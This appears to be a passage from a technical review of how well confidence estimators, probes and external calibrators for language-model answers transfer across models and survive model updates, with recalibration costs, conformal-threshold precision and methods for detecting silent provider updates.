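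Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862 on new questions answered by the seven training models. On thirteen unfamiliar models from eight organisations, where the prompt omits the answering model's name, it averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its AUROC was 0.804 on answers from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained, but with 380 answers the margin of error is at least 0.04 in either direction. Pinocchio's probabilities transferred less well than its rankings. On four unfamiliar open models, its ECE was 0.26 before recalibration and below 0.08 after it.

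Transfer depended heavily on having weaker models in the training pool. The next table gives the mean AUROC on eleven unfamiliar models.

| Training answers from | Number of answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Four strong models | 19,505 | 0.649 |
| The same four and GPT-5-mini | 24,089 | 0.778 |
| All seven models | 32,419 | 0.814 |

Adding GPT-5-mini increased the training data by less than a quarter but raised AUROC by 0.13. More data alone is unlikely to explain this, because 5,000 examples were enough for 96% of full performance in a separate test. Several of the unfamiliar models are small and old, such as Mistral-7B, and probably make kinds of mistakes that strong models rarely make. A calibrator trained only on the best current models may therefore fail on the cheap models that operators use for routine work.

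Pooling improved transfer to a model left out of training. When Hayes and colleagues trained calibrators on two models and tested them on the third, the mean AUROC was 0.843. In an earlier experiment, calibrators trained on one of the three models had mean AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.76 on the other two. A calibrator trained on all three reached 0.878, but its test answers came from the same three models, so it isn't a fair comparison with the single-model calibrators. The benefit of training on two models varied by test model. For GPT-5-mini, AUROC rose from 0.741 with training on the better single model to 0.877 with training on both, but for Qwen3.5 it rose only from 0.776 to 0.790.

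### How much of the score comes from the benchmark?

Pinocchio's test set mixes benchmarks of very different difficulty. The models answered 17% of the questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. A calibrator can therefore score well just by recognising the benchmark, as the RAGTruth detectors did by recognising JSON. The published accuracies imply that giving every answer its benchmark's average accuracy as a score would produce an AUROC of about 0.75 on the main test set. The strongest baseline in the main comparison, which combined stated confidence and answer length, scored 0.649.

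The effect is even larger for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the unfamiliar models. On 700 questions from seven hard benchmarks, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.811, while semantic entropy and four other sampling methods scored between 0.476 and 0.574. Ranking the answers by Llama's average accuracy on each benchmark would score 0.810. Pinocchio didn't have those accuracies, but it could have learned from other models which benchmarks are hard.

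Scoring each benchmark separately removes this advantage. Pinocchio's AUROC then averages 0.793 across the 20 benchmarks for its training models, and about 0.75 across the seven for Llama. The results range from 0.958 on LiveBench, a collection of regularly updated questions, to 0.557 on the HLE questions with images. These figures are a better guide for an operator whose questions are all of one kind. A sampling method called SPUQ beat Pinocchio on two of Llama's seven benchmarks, scoring 0.876 against 0.783 on olympiad mathematics and 0.827 against 0.791 on short factual questions.

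Naming the benchmark in the prompt makes recognition even easier. Pinocchio's AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813 when the prompt omitted the names of both the benchmark and the answering model. Removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name probably accounts for most of the drop. An operator's own questions don't come from a named benchmark, so 0.813 is the more realistic starting point even for familiar models.

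Mixed difficulty also affects the test on unfamiliar benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues excluded five benchmarks at a time from training, and AUROC averaged 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. One excluded group included both HLE and MMMU, and its pooled AUROC was 0.885. When each of the five benchmarks in that group is scored separately, the released calibrator averages only 0.75, even though it trained on all of them. Related benchmarks also stayed in the training data. For example, the calibrator could still learn from two sets of visual mathematics problems when a third was excluded. Excluding a whole subject area lowered AUROC, and recalibration couldn't reverse the drop.

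However, Pinocchio does use the content of the answers. Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that at least one training model got right and at least one got wrong, then compared answers only within each question. AUROC was still 0.726, even though neither the benchmark nor the question's difficulty can help distinguish between answers to the same question.

Some of this ranking could come from the answering model's name, which appears in the prompt, because some models are right more often than others. To test this, the researchers put other models' answers into each prompt without changing the name. Pinocchio's scores still predicted whether the new answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.705. The ranking therefore doesn't depend mainly on the name, but Pinocchio may still be using writing style to identify strong models. Adding or removing hedging phrases such as "I think" changed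 AUROC by less than 0.02, so hedging doesn't explain the ranking.

### Detectors that read another model's text

Some estimators, like the one by Liu and colleagues, run the answer through a different model and apply a probe to that model's activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such detectors to find invented names, dates and citations. They asked models for long factual answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each entity as supported or not. For each of five models, they trained a linear probe and LoRA adapters on that model's labelled answers, then tested the detector on all five models' answers.

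A detector's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from the model it was built on. The source of the training text also mattered little. A detector built on Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on Llama-3.1-8B's. Most of the information these detectors use must therefore be available to any model that reads the text.

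In tests by Obeso and colleagues, detectors built on larger models did better on every model's answers, and every detector did worse on text from larger models. The researchers used the same adapter settings throughout, which gave larger models more trainable parameters, so the larger models' knowledge may not be the only reason their detectors did better. The automatic labels also contain errors, and a person who checked the labels of 50 entities agreed with 84% of them.

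Short trivia answers gave a similar result. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few trainable vectors into a model's input and train them together with a linear probe, without changing the model's weights. They built detectors on three Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-12B, and trained each on its own model's TriviaQA answers. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, which suggests that some of the signal is model-specific. But for most answering models, the best detector was the one built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model. An operator who needs a detector for an API model would therefore do better to use one built on a large open model than one built on a model that resembles the API model.

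These detectors still do poorly on questions from a new dataset. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a detector on two of their three datasets and tested it on the third, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63, even though the same model wrote the answers and read them. A cross-reading detector also needs an extra pass through the second model for every answer, whereas a probe on the answering model uses activations that the model has already computed.

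### Where an outsider should fail

A model judging another model's answers is most likely to fail when the other model is stronger. Suppose a judge solves each question itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If it matches 60% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, its verdicts have an AUROC of (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.80. If it also matches half of the wrong answers, the AUROC falls to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. A weak judge can therefore still be useful if its mistakes differ from the answering model's.

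In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that reason about a solution before giving a verdict. They used 15 models both to write and to judge answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. When the answering model was stronger, judges caught far fewer of its mistakes and were only slightly better at accepting its right answers. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but this depended on difficulty, and on easy problems solving ability made little difference.

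In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a calibrator built on Gemma-3-4B predicted whether Gemma-3-27B's answers on MMLU were correct with 79.4% accuracy. The larger model answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done almost as well. A calibrator built on Gemma-3-27B predicted the smaller model's correctness with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 68.7% when the smaller model predicted its own.

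A weaker judge can sometimes work, because checking a solution can be easier than finding one. On difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that three models were more accurate at judging their own solution steps than at writing them. The paper takes this as a sign that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the models they check. But a model that accepted every step would be equally accurate at both, so the result shows only that the models' judgments were better than accepting every step.

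Pinocchio probably relies on the difficulty of the question and on how wrong answers tend to look, rather than solving most of the problems it judges. A version with 0.8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.861 on text questions, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version on text and images together. If success depended on working out the answer, the larger version should do better. Relying on these cues would explain how a small model can rank GPT-6 Astra's answers at all. But Pinocchio could fail on a stronger model, whose mistakes may look just like its right answers. Pinocchio's AUROC is already only 0.65 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

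A judge that makes only one pass over the text has difficulty with long reasoning. A single wrong step can invalidate a solution that otherwise looks sound, and Pinocchio can't reliably find that step. When Hayes and colleagues used it to score individual reasoning steps, AUROC was 0.53. The 800-character limit may also cut off the end of a long solution, including the final answer. On the benchmarks, raising the limit to 3,000 characters improved AUROC by only 0.006, while lowering it to 200 reduced it by 0.07. Those results are weak evidence about solutions that run to many pages.

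An outside estimator can also go wrong because it lacks information that the answering model had. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Their classifier gave the model an 18% chance of knowing the answer. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the probability rose to 78%. A calibrator that received only the question and the answer "Idaho" would have to judge the answer as if it came from the model's memory.

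An outside estimator can make the opposite mistake when a model summarises a document. A statement may be true in general but contradict the source, and an estimator without the source can't detect the contradiction. Obeso and colleagues trained their detectors to check facts about the world and didn't target this kind of error. An operator can give the calibrator the same documents and search results that the model received, if they fit in its input. Pinocchio reads only the first 1,500 characters of the question, so it would miss most of a long document.

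## What does recalibration cost?

Wrong probabilities usually take little data to correct, but restoring a lost ranking usually takes more. About 100 labelled answers can be enough to correct most of an external calibrator's error on a new model. Restoring a ranking takes either activations from both versions of the model, a few hundred labels to train a new probe, or thousands of labels to train a new external calibrator.

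| Repair | New labels | What it can mend | What it can't mend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the base rate | About 100 per task, to measure accuracy | Probabilities that are off because accuracy changed | Ranking, or a change in how scores are distributed |
| Refit a one- or two-parameter map | About 100 per task | Overconfidence, underconfidence and shifted scores | Ranking |
| Refit a conformal threshold | About 200 per task | Coverage | Ranking, or sets too large to be useful |
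| Realign activations | None | Ranking lost because activations moved | Thresholds, or knowledge that changed |
| Retrain the probe | 128 to 256 per task | Ranking, if the activations still hold a signal | A signal that isn't there |
| Retrain the external calibrator | Thousands | Ranking on new models and subjects | Errors that leave no trace in the text |

Realignment needs no labels, but it ranks fourth because the operator needs access to the model's activations and must have kept the old version or a record of its activations.

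### Shifting the base rate

The simplest repair uses one number, the model's new accuracy. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that were right before the change. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score $s$ is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{p(s\mid \text{right})}{p(s\mid \text{wrong})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how often right and wrong answers get the score $s$. If it stays the same while accuracy moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, only the last factor changes:

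$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the opening example, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. The odds of a right answer fell from 4 to 1, so the operator divides the odds at every score by 4. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 2.25, or a probability of 2.25/3.25 = 0.69. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 0.25, or a probability of 0.20. The correction lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.19.

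The new accuracy has to be estimated from a random sample of labeled answers. With 100 labels and a true accuracy of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 5 points. An estimate of 45% would change a score of 0.9 to 0.65, and an estimate of 55% would change it to 0.73.

The formula fails when the score distributions of right and wrong answers change. Suppose the model now gets 300 questions wrong that it used to answer correctly with a score of 0.9, and the new wrong answers keep that score. Accuracy is again 50%, but now 375 of the 750 answers scored 0.9 are right, as are 125 of the 250 scored 0.5. Both groups are right half the time, but the formula still gives 0.69 and 0.20. The scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and no correction to the numbers can change that.

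Under the same assumption, an operator could estimate the new accuracy without labels. If 84% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones score 0.9, an overall share of 61% at that score implies an accuracy of 50%. A 2018 method by Lipton and colleagues relies on this assumption to correct classifiers. But with the forgotten facts, the share of answers scored 0.9 stays at 75%, so the estimate would stay at 80% and the operator would change nothing. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats a changed loan default rate as only one possible cause of miscalibration and tests whether that explanation fits the data.

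The assumption failed badly for the French probe that Kyriakou and colleagues tested in Russian. Correcting for the base rate would have removed little of the error.

### Refitting the map

If $z$ is the log-odds of the old score, the base-rate correction adds a constant to $z$, so it is Platt scaling with the slope $a$ fixed at 1. Fitting the slope as well corrects a second kind of error. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) explains that a slope between 0 and 1 moves scores that are too extreme towards 0.5, a slope above 1 moves scores that are too close to 0.5 away from it, and the intercept $b$ corrects scores that are skewed towards 0 or 1.

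A strictly increasing map keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't restore a lost ranking. With the forgotten facts, the best Platt fit has a slope of 0 and gives every answer a probability of 0.5, so an operator who looked only at ECE would think recalibration had worked.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the expected squared error of a remapped score into three parts:

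$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{information the score hides} + \text{error in the map}$$

Refitting reduces only the last part. In their example, every answer has a score of 0.9, 80% are right, and the wrong ones all come from confusing minutes with hours. Remapping 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. Only an estimator that can detect questions about time could remove all of the remaining 0.16.

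Pinocchio provides the best measurements for the part that a map can correct. Hayes and colleagues fitted maps on 100 labelled answers from each of four models not used to train Pinocchio, tested them on the remaining answers, and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

| Answering model | AUROC | ECE before | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
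| Gemma-2-9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| All four pooled | 0.810 | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |

Isotonic regression isn't always better than Platt scaling. When Hayes and colleagues excluded whole subject areas from training and then recalibrated with about 100 labels, ECE fell from 0.271 to 0.050 with Platt scaling and to 0.080 with isotonic regression. On three models that Pinocchio was trained on, the two methods had nearly the same average ECE (0.064 and 0.063, down from 0.096), but isotonic regression lowered AUROC from 0.874 to 0.866 by creating tied scores. With only about 100 labels, Platt scaling seems the safer default unless the calibration errors clearly don't fit its sigmoid curve.

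Part of the remaining ECE is measurement noise. The tests on those three models used about 550 answers each, or about 37 per bin if spread evenly over 15 bins. With that few answers per bin, even a perfectly calibrated estimator would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. More labels for fitting could therefore have lowered the measured 0.064 only slightly.

### Maps fitted without labels

Two recent methods try to avoid the need for labels. In one, Dey and colleagues fit an isotonic map to a correctness probe's predictions, rather than real outcomes, on unlabelled questions from the target. Probe errors that cancel out among answers with the same score don't bias the map. But if the probe's predictions are ten points too high throughout, the map's will be too, however many unlabelled questions the operator adds. They prove that this limit applies to any map fitted from unlabelled inputs and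 a fixed probe.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct a strong model using a weaker but better-calibrated one. The method can guarantee an improvement only if the two models' probabilities can't both be calibrated. For example, mean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for the same events can't both be right, because a calibrated model's mean probability equals the actual rate. The operator also has to know that the weaker model is better calibrated, which again requires labels unless an earlier test still applies.

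Checking whether a new map is an improvement also takes labels. Dey and colleagues compared two statistical tests that limit the risk of adopting a map that doesn't help. Across 47,400 simulated choices, one test led to the adoption of a map with lower error on held-out data 43% of the time, and the other only 15%. Some of the remaining cases may have had no improvement to find, but the difference shows that using a conservative test can mean rejecting many useful maps when labels are scarce.

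### Refitting a conformal threshold

Setting a conformal threshold requires labelled examples scored by the current model. *Continual Calibration* keeps a separate store of labelled examples for each task, never trains on it, and recomputes the threshold from it after each update. The paper calls this calibration replay. The table compares calibration replay with the alternatives for Llama-3 8B after a mixed series of fine-tunes, with a coverage target of 90%.

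| Strategy | Coverage lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task's examples | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks' examples pooled | 5.6 |
| One threshold per task, 200 labels each | 1.8 |
| One threshold per task, 1,000 fresh labels each | 1.1 |

Temperature scaling can undo a change that multiplies all the logits by the same factor. But the researchers chose the temperature to maximize the probability of the correct labels, which doesn't guarantee 90% coverage. Fine-tuning may also have changed the logits in other ways.

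The pooled threshold fails because its guarantee applies to the mixture of tasks, not to each task. With ten equally common tasks, 93% coverage on nine and 63% on the tenth averages 90%. This meets a 90% target overall, but the prediction sets for the tenth task miss the right answer 37% of the time. *Continual Calibration* bounds this shortfall by how much a task's distribution differs from the mixture, so pooling is safest for tasks that resemble each other.

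Refitting takes little computation because the model only has to score the 1,600 stored examples (200 for each of eight tasks) once. But a new threshold can restore coverage just by adding more candidates to each set. The study's tables include coverage but not set size, so they don't show how informative the sets were after refitting.

A threshold for flagging harmful prompts is similarly easy to reset. Shire and Kim recomputed theirs from 1,000 stored harmless prompts, and the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target on average in all nine of their first tests. But detection did not always recover. In the test with the largest failure, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update.

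### How precise is a threshold from 100 labels?

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An operator has only one, and coverage with that set may be above or below 90%. The size of this variation follows from how split conformal prediction picks the threshold.

Coverage is again $F(\hat q)$, the share of right answers with a nonconformity score up to the threshold. If the scores are continuous, the values $F(S_1), \dots, F(S_n)$ for $n$ calibration examples are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, so coverage is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers. For it to equal $u$, $k-1$ of the numbers must fall below $u$, one at $u$, and $n-k$ above it, which gives a density proportional to

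$$u^{k-1}(1-u)^{n-k}$$

This is the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its mean and variance are

$$\frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad \frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}$$

With 100 labels and a 90% target, $k$ is 91. True coverage then has a mean of 91/101, just over 90%, and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{91\cdot 10/(101^2\cdot 102)}$, or 3.0 points. The last column of the next table gives the probability that at least one of ten tasks, each with its own calibration set, has a true coverage below 87%.

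| Labels per task | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that one of ten tasks is below 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 80% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 2% |

The standard deviation is roughly $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. If an operator reuses the same examples after every update, the sampling error also tends to persist. For example, a set with unusually easy questions will produce a threshold that is too strict each time.

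The arithmetic also explains most of the coverage loss that remained after calibration replay. The guarantee puts average coverage at or slightly above 90%, so the remaining loss of 1.8 points is probably the typical gap from 90% in either direction. With 200 labels, the expected gap is about 1.7 points. *Continual Calibration* also varied the number of stored labels, and the remaining loss was 4.8 points with 50 labels, 2.9 with 100, 0.9 with 500 and 0.6 with 1,000.

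### Repairs that can restore a ranking

Duan planned four repairs and started with the least demanding, realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old ones. Score calibration, training a new classifier on a few labels, and full retraining were to follow only if realignment failed, and it never did. Score calibration would almost certainly have failed, because the test was whether AUROC recovered, and AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, which calibration generally preserves. When an estimator's ranking is intact, refitting the score-to-probability map or the threshold should come before realignment.

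A simpler repair that needs no new labels can make a probe worse. Before applying a linear probe, developers often standardise each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Shire and Kim recomputed these two numbers on the updated model. When they used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as in the probe's training data, the false-alarm rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When they used ordinary traffic, of which only 1% was harmful, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target, and the repair was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine tests. A correctness probe could have the same problem when an update changes the proportion of right answers, because that would also shift the mean.

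Retraining a probe can take only a few hundred labelled answers, even though the probe has thousands of inputs. In *From Signals to Transfer*, the AUROC of linear probes for Qwen-3-8B improved steadily up to about 128 to 256 labelled answers and only modestly after that. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training examples. AUROC also measures only ranking, so a developer who wants accurate probabilities needs another 100 labels or so to fit the map from scores to probabilities. The number of wrong answers in the labelled set matters too. If the model is right 95% of the time, 256 random answers include only about 13 wrong ones for the probe to learn from.

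An external calibrator takes far more data to train because it has to learn what wrong answers look like from text alone. Training Pinocchio on about 32,000 labelled answers took two to three hours on four GPUs, so labels are the main expense. Pinocchio came close to full performance with 5,000 examples and reached 91% of it with 2,000.

Retraining an estimator can improve it in ways that fitting a new calibration map can't. Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on a task it had not been trained on, judging whether a generated image matched its description, and its AUROC was 0.736. After further training on labelled images from four image generators, its AUROC averaged 0.953 on images from a fifth generator.

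### A budget for ten tasks and monthly updates

The table assumes an operator whose model handles ten tasks and changes every month. It also assumes that each update produces new answers that somebody has to grade, at three minutes per answer. The probe needs 256 labels per task for training and 100 for its map. The external calibrator needs 5,000 labels shared across tasks and 100 per task for its maps.

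| Repair after every update | Labels per update | Labels per year | Hours of grading per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit ten maps | 1,000 | 12,000 | 600 |
| Refit ten thresholds | 2,000 | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Retrain ten probes and refit their maps | 3,560 | 42,720 | 2,136 |
| Retrain one external calibrator and refit its maps | 6,000 | 72,000 | 3,600 |

Retraining all ten probes every month would take more than one full-time grader. It would take less grading to collect 100 labels per task each month, refit every map, and retrain only the probes whose ranking has clearly failed. If two probes fail each month, the operator needs about 1,500 labels a month, or 900 hours of grading a year. The same 100 labels can be used to identify the failed probes, but only roughly. If half the answers are right and the AUROC is 0.75, its standard error is about 0.05, so the operator would often detect a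 drop to 0.65 but not a drop to 0.72.

The budget is much smaller for tasks with fixed reference answers, such as multiple-choice questions or short facts. The correct answer doesn't depend on the model, so the operator pays for the 2,000 threshold labels once and afterwards only runs each new version on the stored questions. Replacing a tenth of the questions each month would take 200 new labels and keep up with gradual changes in what users ask. The operator must also keep the stored questions out of all fine-tuning data, or the model will look more reliable on them than it is on new ones.

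Expert labels can make recalibration much more expensive. In an illustration of medical routing, Hayes and colleagues assume, rather than measure, a cost of $25 per physician review. At that price, even the 12,000 labels for refitting maps would cost $300,000 a year.

### When a model supplies the labels

Most developers therefore use another model as a judge. In *From Signals to Transfer*, probes trained on a judge's labels had higher AUROCs than those trained on labels from word overlap or AlignScore. But the best judge varied with the task. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for short answers and GPT-5.4 Mini for claims in longer texts, where it agreed with people substantially more often.

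A judge's errors carry over into the recalibrated probabilities. Suppose a judge mislabels 6% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones. If 95% of a group of answers are right, the judge will mark 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06, or about 90%, as right. Even a group with no errors would appear to be only 94% right, so a well-fitted recalibration map would give almost no answer a probability above 0.94. A system that accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.95 would reject nearly all of them.

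Conformal thresholds have a different weakness. If the target is 90% coverage, and 5% of the reference answers are wrong and get very low probability from the model, the threshold has to rise to cover about 95% of the correct ones. This makes the sets larger than necessary. If more than 10% are wrong, the threshold has to allow answers to which the model gives almost no probability, and the sets become useless.

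Labeling errors are harder to handle when they depend on the answer. A judge is most likely to miss a convincing mistake, which often has a high score already, and refitting on the judge's labels would confirm that score. Hayes and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade five of their 20 benchmarks, although it had also written some of the answers. They found grading problems in only 18 of 12,972 labels, but they were looking for unusual cases, so their audit doesn't measure how often people would disagree with the judge. They also counted refusals as wrong, whereas Deng and colleagues counted "I don't know" as truthful. An operator who combines labels made under both rules will get probabilities that match neither rule.

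A small number of human labels can correct a judge's estimate of accuracy. In prediction-powered inference, which Dey and colleagues use to compare repairs, the judge grades many answers and a person regrades a random few. The average difference, human grade minus judge grade, is then added to the judge's overall rate. For example, the judge might grade 2,000 answers and mark 67% correct, and a person might regrade 100 of them and find the judge's rate two points too low. The corrected accuracy is 69%. If the person and the judge disagree on 6% of the regraded answers, the standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 300 human labels.

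### When the right answer comes late

It may take months to learn whether a forecast, a piece of medical advice or an answer to a research problem was right. If labels take three months and the model changes monthly, each new label is for an answer from a model three versions old. A recalibration map fitted on such labels is valid only if the updates since then changed neither accuracy nor scores.

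One option is to avoid probabilities for these tasks and accept a fixed share of answers. Shire and Kim tested a version of this by setting the new threshold to flag the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. The false-alarm rate stayed within 9% of its target as long as the mix of prompts was stable. But when harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, the threshold became far too strict, and in seven of the nine tests the false-alarm rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target. Similarly, accepting a fixed share of answers doesn't account for changes in the model's accuracy.

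When labels arrive gradually, the operator can adjust the map slightly after each one. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* does this with online logistic regression and reports good results on data with and without drift. The method still depends on which answers get labeled, and these are often a biased sample because people tend to check answers the system has flagged as doubtful. In the example where accuracy fell to 50%, reviewers who saw only answers scored 0.5 would find 20% of them right. If the operator took that for the model's overall accuracy, the base-rate formula would turn 0.9 into 0.36 instead of 0.69. Sending reviewers a small random sample of all answers avoids this error, but they will then spend some of their time on answers that are probably right.

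## How can an operator notice that calibration has slipped?

An operator can confirm that calibration has slipped only by comparing the estimator's scores with graded answers. A stale estimator causes no crashes or logged errors. It still returns numbers between 0 and 1, and the model's answers read as fluently as before. Tracking accuracy doesn't reliably help, because a threshold can fail while accuracy holds, as it did for Llama-3 8B in *Continual Calibration*. Grading is expensive, so it helps to know when the model has changed, but providers don't always disclose changes.

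### Changes behind an unchanged name

Even a dated model name doesn't guarantee a fixed model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. The study sent 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated the same prompts a year later. The overall pattern of nine effects, such as the bonus for an elite university, had changed (p = 0.005), while another repeat five weeks later showed no detectable difference. However, no single effect changed significantly after the strictest correction for multiple testing, and the 2025 records don't show which model served the requests. The study measured bias rather than confidence, but a change that alters a model's decisions could easily alter its confidence scores too.

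Changes can also come quickly. Facchini found that the bonus Claude Fable 5.1 gave for an elite university grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The notice that providers promise ranges from none to six months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed over two months under the same API name.

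*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure. The weights may stay the same while the provider edits a hidden system prompt, adjusts a safety filter or routes requests differently. All nine providers examined in the paper offer versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. None publishes enough for an outsider to match a response to the model version in the provider's own safety evaluation. Some general names are meant to point to different models over time. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name deepseek-chat in service since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

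Outsiders can detect many of these changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and request one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and compare the averages from two periods. On small open models, the test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though LoRA changes were harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for rerunning 100 algebra questions.

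Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Endpoints averaged 0.86 changes a year, so an operator who uses ten can expect eight or nine. The true number may be higher, because the researchers counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation.

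This test can show an operator when to check the estimator, but not what changed or whether the scores are still valid. It also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned them.

### Two worlds with the same scores

An operator can't tell from unlabelled data whether an estimator is still calibrated. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 tax questions in December, each with a score of 0.9, and 900 of the answers are right. In January the government changes the tax rates, which makes 300 of the right answers wrong. If users ask the same questions again, the assistant gives the same answers with the same scores and identical activations, but only 600 of the answers are now right.

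A monitor that uses only questions, answers, scores and activations has the same data in both months, so it must be equally likely to raise an alarm in both. If the operator limits false alarms to 5%, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of detecting the failure, however much unlabelled data it collects. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call this kind of change concept shift and give the example of new clinical guidelines that change the correct label for the same patient data.

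Model updates raise the same problem, as *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* showed, so an unchanged score distribution doesn't clear an update.

A change in the distribution of scores doesn't prove that calibration has slipped either. In the opening example, 750 of 1,000 answers had a score of 0.9 and 250 had a score of 0.5. If users begin to ask easier questions, the split might become 850 to 150. That shift is about seven standard errors, so any reasonable test would detect it. But if 90% of the first group and 50% of the second are still right, the scores are perfectly calibrated.

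Score distributions can still help an operator decide which tasks to label. An operator who can grade 100 extra answers this month might begin with the task whose scores have moved most, much as Duan used a predictor to choose which probes to test first. Some of the 100 should still come from tasks whose scores look stable, since those may be the ones with outdated answers.

### A fixed audit set

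The simplest check with labels is to keep a set of questions with known answers and rerun it whenever the model changes. Kaplan developed a procedure for measuring changes in a model's behavior, such as its willingness to accept harmful requests, and most of it works for calibration too:

1. Before the change, collect the questions and grade the current model's answers. Keep these questions out of all training data.
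2. Run the unchanged model twice and compare the results. The difference shows how much variation is just noise.
3. Test a version with a known change, such as a quantized copy, to find out how large a change the audit can detect.
4. Choose the alarm rule in advance. After each change, rerun the questions with the prompt and settings that users get.
5. Compare the results question by question. If no change appears, state how large a change the audit could have missed.

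The second step matters because a model's answers often vary from one run to the next. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which 25.5% of GPT-4's answers on a radiology exam changed after several months. Without a same-day repeat, we can't say how much of this came from a change in the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did run such repeats in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Their tasks were different, so these figures give only a rough idea of the noise to subtract.

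An audit run with reasoning on could miss a change that affects users who have it off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

The size of the audit set limits how small a slip in calibration an operator can detect. Suppose a conformal threshold should give 90% coverage, and the operator has 200 labelled questions. The standard error of measured coverage is $\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1/200}$, or 2.1 points. A fall to 80% is nearly five standard errors, while a fall to 88% is less than one. In the next table, the operator raises an alarm when the prediction sets contain the right answer for 172 questions or fewer. If true coverage is 90%, this rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time.

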